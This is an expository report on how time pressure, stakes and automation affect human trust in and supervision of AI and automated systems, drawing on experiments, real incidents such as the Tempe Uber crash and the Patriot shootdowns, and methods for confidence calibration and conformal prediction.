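Time pressure may affect people's confidence in themselves more than their trust in an AI system. For *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (2026), Shajari, Liu and colleagues had 30 computing students work with an AI agent that played Pac-Man. The agent asked for directions about every 50 moves. In one round the students had unlimited time to answer, and in the other the agent ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. The researchers report that the time limit didn't affect the students' trust in the agent but lowered their confidence in their own work.

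The students were giving advice, so the experiment doesn't measure reliance on AI advice. They also filled in only one questionnaire after playing both rounds, so the effects of each round are difficult to separate. The share who said they trusted AI rose from 20 to 70 per cent over the session, but the earlier question was about AI agents in general and the later one was about this agent. Still, if urgency does lower self-confidence, the pathology results give some reason to expect more reliance later.

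Time pressure also adds to mental load, which may change how people learn from a system's successes and failures. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in the journal *Human Factors*, examines whether load affects only some of the ways people update their trust from one trial to the next.

A selective effect could matter a good deal. The delta rule described earlier uses one learning rate for good and bad outcomes alike. Suppose instead that a person learns from successes at rate $\alpha_+$ and from failures at rate $\alpha_-$. If the system is right with probability $p$, her estimate of its reliability settles on average at

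$$\hat r = \frac{\alpha_+\, p}{\alpha_+\, p + \alpha_-\,(1-p)}$$

If she learns at the same rate from successes and failures, her estimate settles at the system's true accuracy. If load halved her rate of learning from failures and left her rate of learning from successes unchanged, her estimate for a system that is right 80 per cent of the time would settle at about 89 per cent. She would overtrust it however long she worked with it. This pattern is hypothetical, and load could equally well have the opposite effect.

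Early experiences with an AI tool can also have lasting effects. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied people sorting security alerts with an AI tool in a simulated operations centre. Some participants came to accept its recommendations almost automatically and made decisions faster. Others saw misleading recommendations early on and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. People also accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, regardless of the quality of the alert.

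These results are suggestive at best. Malamas and Koutras didn't vary time pressure or give the number of participants in their method section, and some participants weren't professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, which makes it hard to see how some people could have met errors early and others successes. Perhaps only some of them noticed the errors, in which case the early errors may not have caused the difference between them.

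### High stakes and danger

Short deadlines often come with high stakes, but the two may affect people differently. People seem to accept wrong advice less often when a correct answer matters more to them, according to the review of 22 experiments in the previous section. High stakes give people a reason to check the advice, but they can't do so if the deadline is too short.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the effects of financial pressure and time pressure separately. They had 302 lay people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that judged half of the 24 reviews correctly. For one set of reviews, participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For another, they also lost 80 cents for each mistake. For the last set, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered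 correctly within 30 seconds.

The penalty raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30, but it didn't change which answer was best. It could help only by making people try harder, and there is little sign that it did. They spent about 30 seconds per review with or without the penalty. Under the time limit they took about 20 seconds, so they hurried more than the limit required.

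Accuracy was slightly lower under the time limit, and statistical models confirmed this effect but not any effect on reliance. People who also saw explanations less often switched to correct advice and less often resisted wrong advice under the time limit. Haduong and Smith say that stressed participants relied on the AI more. That would explain why they resisted wrong advice less, but it would also have made them switch to correct advice more often. If the changes were real, people were worse at telling good advice from bad under the time limit.

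Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) found that high risk lowered people's trust in AI advice compared with human advice, but their actual reliance changed less. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews this study and five others.

Apparent danger doesn't reliably make people sceptical of a machine's advice. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants through a building, then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes before. In a simulated drone task, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide whether targets were enemies or civilians and whether to kill them. An artificial agent then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their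 decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Neither experiment compared people in danger, or people making lethal decisions, with a similar group at low stakes, so they can't show whether the stakes raised reliance, lowered it or had no effect. The evacuation also mixes several possible causes of reliance. The alarm made people feel both endangered and hurried, and they might have expected a robot that seemed to belong to the building to lead them to a better exit. In the drone task, an image seen only briefly is hard to judge again from memory, so a second opinion could influence people even when they aren't in a hurry.

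### Why the results conflict

The experiments with time limits differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Time limit | Accuracy of the system | When the advice came | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey, first | 4.5 s, against 9 s | high or low | before | worse performance with and without the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, second | 4.5 s, against 9 s | high or low | after | worse performance only without the aid |
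| Rieger and colleagues | 5 s, against 10 s | 85% | before | worse detection |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 s, not enforced | 0.70 | before | clearly more overreliance |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 s, not enforced | 0.70 | after | marginally more overreliance |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s | accurate on about half the images | with the image | slightly more reliance |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 s | about 50% in the sample | after | worse accuracy, no confirmed change in reliance |

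The effect of a time limit depends on how short it is for the task. Rieger and colleagues describe the experiments by Rice's group as using "extreme time pressure". If a person has so little time that her own search is nearly hopeless, following the aid is the obvious choice. With slightly more time, she may keep searching, do it badly, and not follow the aid. This could explain why Rice's group found that time pressure improved performance and the Berlin laboratory didn't, though nobody seems to have tested both limits in the same task.

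The order of advice matters because people who run out of time can accept the AI's answer if it is already on the screen, or keep their own if they have already given one. Swaroop and colleagues summarise experiments by Cao and colleagues that separately shortened the time for giving a first answer and the time for reconsidering it after seeing the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer didn't consistently raise reliance, while less time to reconsider usually lowered it. The effect a study finds can therefore depend on which stage it shortens.

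The effort of reading advice explains less of the harm from time pressure than one might expect. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people managing uninhabited vehicles more information about the system's reasoning. According to Shajari and colleagues' summary, this improved accuracy but didn't remove the harm from time pressure. If reading effort were the main problem, the extra information should have hurt people who were short of time.

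Some errors are also easier to see than others. A puzzle solver could check the AI's reason against the rules on the screen, so a glance might be enough to reject a wrong medicine. A pathologist can't verify a figure of 40 per cent without counting cells, and a luggage screener who sees a red light can verify it only by inspecting the bag. Time pressure should do the least harm in tasks where a partial check catches most errors.

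Over a longer period, feedback affects how much people rely on AI advice. Neither the puzzle solvers nor the people judging hotel reviews learned during the main task whether the advice had been right. Swaroop and colleagues also made the AI's first two recommendations the best ones, because early errors can make people distrust a system. Someone who sees a system fail in her first hour at work may ignore its advice when she is rushed.

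### From puzzles to trained operators

The puzzle and hotel-review studies probably show the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. When time is short, people generally skip checks and fall back on the answer already available, and the pathologists shifted towards the AI in a similar way. Swaroop and colleagues note that, according to earlier work, experts may behave much like online participants, but nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

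Time pressure probably changes experts' reliance on AI advice less, partly because trained people lose less when they hurry. The timers reduced the unaided puzzle solvers' score by almost a quarter, whereas the countdown increased the unaided pathologists' average error by about an eighth. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but an expert who can recognise a pattern at a glance has less need for advice.

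However, the experiments may understate how much checking people would give up with an accurate operational system. In the puzzle study, four in ten recommendations were flawed, so participants had frequent reasons to stay alert. Users of a tool that is right 99 times in 100 have very few, and a hurried operator could skip her checks for weeks before anything went wrong.

The time pressure in these experiments also differs from the pressure in real work. Puzzle solvers could ignore their timer without penalty, while a dispatcher who takes too long may lose a patient. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down. Someone with a long queue can hurry through the easy cases to spend more time on a difficult one, but a fixed limit for each image prevents this.

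Finally, operators often work under rules that determine whether they should follow the system, as a pilot does when responding to a collision advisory. These experiments have little bearing on such cases. They apply more directly to a security analyst sorting alerts or a dispatcher judging a call, who has to decide each time whether to accept the advice.

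## What has happened when people supervise such systems or act with them in real operations?

In the experiments on time pressure, people got advice and then made the decision themselves. In many real operations, the machine does the work while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Psychologists had good reasons to think people were poorly suited to this role long before cars used neural networks.

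### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants with automatic controllers. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators usually end up watching the controller and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

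Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can copy out readings without taking them in.

Operators can't really check the controller's decisions, because a computer makes them faster than a person could and takes more into account. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If engineers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear how far the operators' judgement of the results can be trusted.

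Taking over is even harder. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and makes the process swing. She then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from her own corrections. She also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information, usually while the process is behaving strangely.

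Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. Learned systems often fail without any obvious sign. For example, a vision network still gives an answer when its interpretation of the image is badly wrong.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If the process can run on safely for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator, although this can't prepare them for faults that nobody has anticipated. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they shouldn't build the plant. A car that gives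 its driver two seconds to correct a dangerous steering error would not meet this requirement.

She ends by suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. In an invented example, a controller fails once in 100 shifts, and its operators get enough practice to recover from 95 per cent of the failures. That leaves 5 accidents in 10,000 shifts. A better controller fails once in 1,000 shifts, but its operators are out of practice and recover from only 40 per cent of the failures, which leaves 6 accidents over the same period. A tenfold gain in reliability will often outweigh the loss of practice, but an organisation can't assume so without measuring how well its staff recover from failures.

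### Complacency and the lumberjack effect

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who stop monitoring a machine closely enough. This complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

Complacency is partly a sensible way to divide attention. A person who does three jobs while also monitoring a reliable machine should check the machine least. She is wrong only if the machine's failure rate and the harm a failure would do justify checking more often than she does, and one missed failure isn't enough to show that.

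The effect of automation also depends on how much of a task it takes over, which researchers call the degree of automation (DOA). It rises, for example, as a hospital system goes from flagging abnormal readings to suggesting a diagnosis, recommending a drug, and running the pump that delivers it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that a higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

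In the meta-analysis, more automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34). The harm was greatest when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions (−0.90), though that figure seems to come from only two studies. People who choose the actions themselves may do better after a breakdown because they keep better track of the situation.

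Most participants in the earlier studies were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claimed trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. They found no support for it and concluded that the claim had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test. The researchers varied how automated the computerised procedure system was, but the failure was in a valve in the plant. The procedure system kept working, so more automation should help operators deal with the broken valve. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop fitted the lumberjack effect. The point about the valve is persuasive, but a flaw in one test isn't evidence about professionals,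 and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

The meta-analysis also leaves a gap for learned systems, because it counted only breakdowns in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. A learned system is more likely to keep running with a wrong output, so the person must first notice the error.

### Drivers who have to take over

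Studies of drivers provide the most data on how long people take to intervene. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once. With conditional automation, she may do something else until the car signals her to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, measured from the request or the hazard until the driver intervened. The mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres in that time.

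Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took less than a second, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so takeover time partly reflects how soon they choose to act, and engineers can't treat it as a fixed human limit.

Comparisons within the same experiments are more informative. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, or about 41 metres at the same speed, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This fits Bainbridge's concern about practice, because the owner of a reliable car may go months between takeovers.

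A designer can't plan for the average driver, since many drivers are slower. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. One experiment they list, by Körber and colleagues (2016), gives an idea of the size of this tail. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.97, and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times, they work out as follows:

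| Traffic | Average | 1 driver in 20 takes longer than | 1 driver in 100 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.6 s | 4.4 s | 5.6 s |
| Dense | 3.5 s | 5.7 s | 7.1 s |

With a warning 5.6 seconds ahead, 1 driver in 100 would therefore take over too late in light traffic, compared with about 1 in 20 in dense traffic. Studies disagree about the effect of traffic, though. Zhang and colleagues also found slower takeovers with traffic around, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports faster ones as traffic increases. Heavier traffic may make the driver's decision harder but also make her more alert.

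Liang and colleagues argue against a fixed warning time and propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation, then add a buffer. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. The proposal assumes that the car can detect several seconds ahead that it is about to reach its limits, which a learned system may fail to do.

Almost all the experiments used driving simulators, and only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled took place in a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported in real vehicles. The people at the wheel were probably trained test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so this result doesn't show that ordinary drivers are faster on the road.

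The measurement also ends too early to show whether the driver avoided the danger. Liang and colleagues note that researchers generally count a takeover as soon as the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent of its travel. Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, warned in a 2020 talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that it covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it. They added that collisions come from the outliers, which averages hide.

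Above all, 486 of the 520 averages came from conditions in which the car issued a request, so they provide little evidence about drivers who get no request and have to discover the failure themselves.

### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

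The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

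No driver could have used that alert. A request at 1.2 seconds would also have come too late for most people, given the average of 2.72 seconds in the studies above. A request at first detection would probably have been early enough, but nothing at that point would have prompted the software to issue one. If the car had sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't classify, its operator would soon have started ignoring the alarms.

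The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber, which had earlier cut its test crews from two people to one, for doing too little about operators' complacency.

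Both the learned and the programmed parts of the system contributed to the fatal behaviour. Learned perception produced the changing labels, while programmed rules discarded the positions and caused the delay. Konaev and colleagues note that the system recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by walking beside a bicycle. One crash can't show how often supervisors miss such failures, but it does show that a company can't count a person as a safeguard merely because she is in the driver's seat.

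### Driver assistance on public roads

Ordinary owners of some cars on sale now also have to supervise such systems. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, as long as they keep watching. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of BlueCruise in 2024 after two fatal night-time crashes in which cars using the system hit stationary vehicles on a highway. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covered about 129,000 cars. It reported that Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 miles an hour and above, to limit braking for false detections.

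Uber made the same trade-off. Engineers reduce false alarms by letting the system miss some real hazards, and leave the driver to deal with them. A driver who doesn't know about the 62-mile-an-hour rule has no particular reason to look harder at that speed. Because the exception rarely comes up, she learns from hundreds of uneventful journeys that the car brakes when it should.

In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their "Full Self-Driving" software had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. Tesla requires the driver to supervise this largely learned system at all times, and the investigation was partly about whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. If a car has been slowing for a red light and then sets off, the driver has perhaps a second to decide whether this is a mistake.

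Such investigations cover only failures, so they can't show whether the systems make driving safer or more dangerous overall. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed earlier findings on how supervision affects drivers' mental workload and glances away from the road. Some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving.

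### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Military air defence shows what can happen when a person has the authority to stop a system but little information for deciding whether to. The Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and uses programmed rules to classify them by features such as speed and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado after the system mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars, killing both crew members. In April, a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

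The crew that fired on the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't check the system's classification against a wider picture of the air traffic. British investigators found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. They also thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

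Waiting to check the track would have done little harm if it was an aircraft but could have been fatal if it was a missile, so the right choice depended on how likely a missile was. A US Defense Science Board task force later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy launched nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights per missile, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The crew couldn't have worked this out in the moment, but the people who wrote the rules and the training could have done so beforehand.

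The Patriot shootdowns are standard examples of overreliance, in the narrow sense that people accepted a wrong output. It is less clear that a better-calibrated crew would have acted differently with the information available to the battery that shot down the Tornado. The shootdowns also show that people can place this kind of trust in a system that isn't learned. These cases can't establish how often crews correctly followed a Patriot classification, and the task force credited the system with success against the ballistic missiles it engaged. They also don't support a general rule that operators should hesitate, because hesitation in a real missile attack could kill the crew and the people they are protecting.

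### A system that pulls up for the pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is also programmed and acts in seconds, but pilots have generally come to trust it, with good reason. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't responded, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control.

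In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened too readily would be a serious nuisance and perhaps a danger. The system's developers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing crashes, so it waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so. This means it can't prevent every crash, but when it does act, the pilot almost always needs it. Two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other as an intervention approaches, so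 the pilot can see it coming and can override it.

Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service. Most accepted and trusted it, and news of the lives it had saved strengthened that trust, though many remained sceptical to a healthy degree. When the system went wrong, pilots tended to blame a hardware fault rather than conclude that the whole idea was unsound. The study also found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew, since a cue that shows exactly how much room remains may tempt a pilot to use it up.

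The pilot has even less time than the Patriot crew had, but she also has less to decide, because the system acts without her agreement. An unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, whereas an unnecessary missile launch can kill. The system's narrow job also makes it easy to learn, so a pilot can know before take-off what will trigger it and what it will do, even if she is unconscious when it acts.

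The interviews can't show how much the rarity of false activations contributed to pilots' trust, because pilots heard about the saves at the same time and nobody flew with a version designed to activate falsely more often. The case also doesn't show that a learned system could earn the same trust, because engineers can write down and check both the terrain map and the recovery manoeuvre. Some designers use a programmed component of this kind to take over from a learned one.

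### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

Evidence from crashes and interviews doesn't show what would have happened without the machine. Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised trial at the emergency call centre in Copenhagen, where a learned model analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the patient's chance of survival, so the dispatcher needs to recognise an arrest quickly and tell the caller what to do.

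The model had looked promising on recordings of emergency calls. In a 2019 study, Blomberg and colleagues ran it on about 108,000 of them. It recognised 84.1 per cent of the cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 72.5 per cent. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

In the trial, the model flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 live calls. Half the flags, chosen at random, produced an alert on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better.

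The model found more arrests than the dispatchers did but made little difference to them, probably because most of the arrests it flagged were ones they would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5 per cent of arrests overall but 90.5 per cent of those that the model flagged. An alert could help only with the remaining 9.5 per cent, which would be about 30 of the 318 patients in the alert group. In terms of the reliance measures described earlier, there were few cases in which only the advice was right.

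False alarms may also have made the alerts less effective. Only about one alert in eight was for a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers who ignored an alert that contradicted their own impression were usually right. The alert didn't show what in the call had triggered it, and dispatchers had to assess it while talking to a frightened caller. The National Academies committee had judged that human-AI teams won't outperform people or AI alone unless the people can, among other things, predict the system's behaviour and make accurate decisions based on its output. Alerts that gave no reasons did little to help dispatchers do either.

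The trial randomised which flags produced an alert, so its results can show what effect the alerts had. But it tested only one model and one form of alert, in a service whose dispatchers were already good. It measured recognition and was far too small to detect a modest effect on survival. A model that specialised in the calls dispatchers tend to miss might save more people even if it were less accurate overall.

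### Learned agents in a fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, announced in 2019, aimed to increase pilots' trust in automated air combat. It began with dogfighting because the task is dangerous but has fairly clear rules. In a simulated contest in August 2020, a Heron Systems agent trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The agent had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, and it took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid pilots from taking in training. Its win in that simulator gave pilots little reason to fly alongside it.

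From December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In September 2023, it manoeuvred at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but according to DARPA, they didn't need to during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

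That last figure shows impressive engineering, but it complicates any claim about trust, because a safety pilot who learned on Monday how the agent tended to turn might be flying with a different agent on Friday. The safety pilots were also test pilots with a switch within reach and no other urgent work. Those conditions are close to the best possible for supervising a learned system, and an operational pilot wouldn't have them.

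The programme studied trust more directly with a jet trainer at the University of Iowa. Automation flew the aircraft while the pilot worked on a battle-management task, and sensors recorded, among other things, where the pilot looked. A pilot who keeps looking up to check the aircraft presumably trusts the automation less than one who concentrates on the other task. But a pilot who never looks up may be trusting a good system appropriately or may be complacent. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the pilot's glances with when the automation made mistakes.

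The Air Force wants to use such agents in uncrewed wingmen. Konaev and colleagues describe an earlier programme, Skyborg, to develop cheap autonomous drones that could fly ahead of crewed fighters, carry sensors closer to the enemy and take risks that commanders wouldn't accept for a person. Under its successor, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October 2025. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframe, so it can replace one without the other. After a software change, an aircraft that a pilot knows well could behave differently.

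First flights of uncrewed wingmen prove that the aircraft can fly, but provide almost no evidence that a fighter pilot can supervise several of them in combat. Public accounts don't make clear how much of the aircraft's behaviour is learned. The pilot will also have to fly her own aircraft and watch an enemy, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under such conditions. Nobody will be aboard the wingmen to take over.

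## Can the system tell its partner when it is likely to be wrong?

A pilot with several uncrewed wingmen can't watch all of them, and she can't judge a particular decision well from their average success rate. A confidence score, which is a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right, could help her. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time when she decides alone, as in the earlier example, and has no time for a check. She should accept any output that is more than 80 per cent likely to be right and overrule the rest. This only works if the score is accurate. If her screen shows 90 per cent for outputs that are right 70 per cent of the time, she will accept answers that are less likely to be right than her own.

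### How a confidence score works

Most classifiers produce a confidence score as a by-product. The network computes a raw number $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two possible answers and raw numbers of 2.2 and 0, the first answer gets a probability of about 90 per cent. The probabilities always add up to 1, but nothing in the formula makes them match how often the network is right. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, according to Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*

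To test confidence calibration, engineers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and count how many in each bin were right. Here are 100 invented predictions:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 9 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in each bin out of $n$ in total:

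$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

In the table this is $0.5 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.5$ percentage points. The bottom row contributes little, and its gap could easily be due to chance, since it contains only 20 predictions.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by the same constant $T$ before applying softmax. Engineers choose $T$ using cases that the network didn't train on. With $T = 2$, the raw numbers 2.2 and 0 become 1.1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 90 to 75 per cent. The order of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Nizri and colleagues used a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true probability never falls as the stated one rises. It cut the ECE of their rain forecaster from 8.9 points to 0.8.

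To build an ensemble, engineers train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. This takes more computing than a single network. If five networks put the chance that an object is a pedestrian at 95, 90, 55, 40 and 30 per cent, the ensemble's answer is 62 per cent, and the wide spread is also a sign that this answer may be wrong. But the networks usually share the same training data, so they can all make the same mistake with high confidence.

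A useful confidence score has a low ECE and also differs between good and bad outputs. The system in the table was right 77 times in 100, so it could reach an ECE of zero by reporting 77 per cent every time, but its user would learn nothing about which outputs to doubt. In the earlier example, a user who overrode the system on 80 per cent of the hard cases and 20 per cent of the easy ones gained almost nothing. If a confidence score let her lower the 20 per cent to 5, the team's accuracy would rise from 92 to about 94.6 per cent.

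### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true answer. Suppose engineers want the set to contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time, and have 99 calibration cases with known answers. For each case they compute an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true answer. They take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new case, the system outputs every answer whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

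The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the error score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of landing in the lowest 90 places, which puts the true answer in the set. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score at position

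$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The argument doesn't require the network's probabilities to be any good. A poor network will simply produce larger sets.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15 per cent. A program analysing an emergency call assigns 70 per cent to cardiac arrest, 20 per cent to a seizure and 10 per cent to fainting, so the dispatcher sees "cardiac arrest or seizure". This helps her if one question can distinguish the two, or if the same first instruction suits both. A collision-avoidance system that output "climb or descend" would not help the pilot, even if it reported its uncertainty accurately.

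The 90 per cent is also an average over all cases. Suppose 90 per cent of cases are common and 10 per cent are rare, and the sets contain the truth for 98 per cent of the common ones but only 18 per cent of the rare ones:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.90$$

The system meets its guarantee while failing on most of the rare cases, which may be the ones that matter in emergency work. Engineers can compute a separate cutoff for each group if they know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each. A 90 per cent target needs at least 9 calibration cases per group, and a 99 per cent target needs at least 99, which may be hard to find for a rare kind of emergency.

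### Unfamiliar conditions

Confidence scores and conformal guarantees both become less reliable under distribution shift, because they depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The driving system described earlier was right 91 per cent of the time on its test drives but only 75 per cent on a foggier route. If it reports 91 per cent confidence everywhere, it is perfectly calibrated on the test drives, but its score is 16 points too high on the foggier route. The conformal guarantee also fails if the rare cases in the last example become half of all cases, because the sets then contain the correct answer only 58 per cent of the time.

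In these examples only the mix of cases changes. An input unlike anything in training can be worse, because softmax divides 100 per cent among the classes the network was trained on. A network trained only on trucks, buses and tanks may well label a cow a truck with 97 per cent confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on increasingly distorted data and found that calibration generally got worse as the distortion grew, even after temperature scaling, though ensembles held up better than most.

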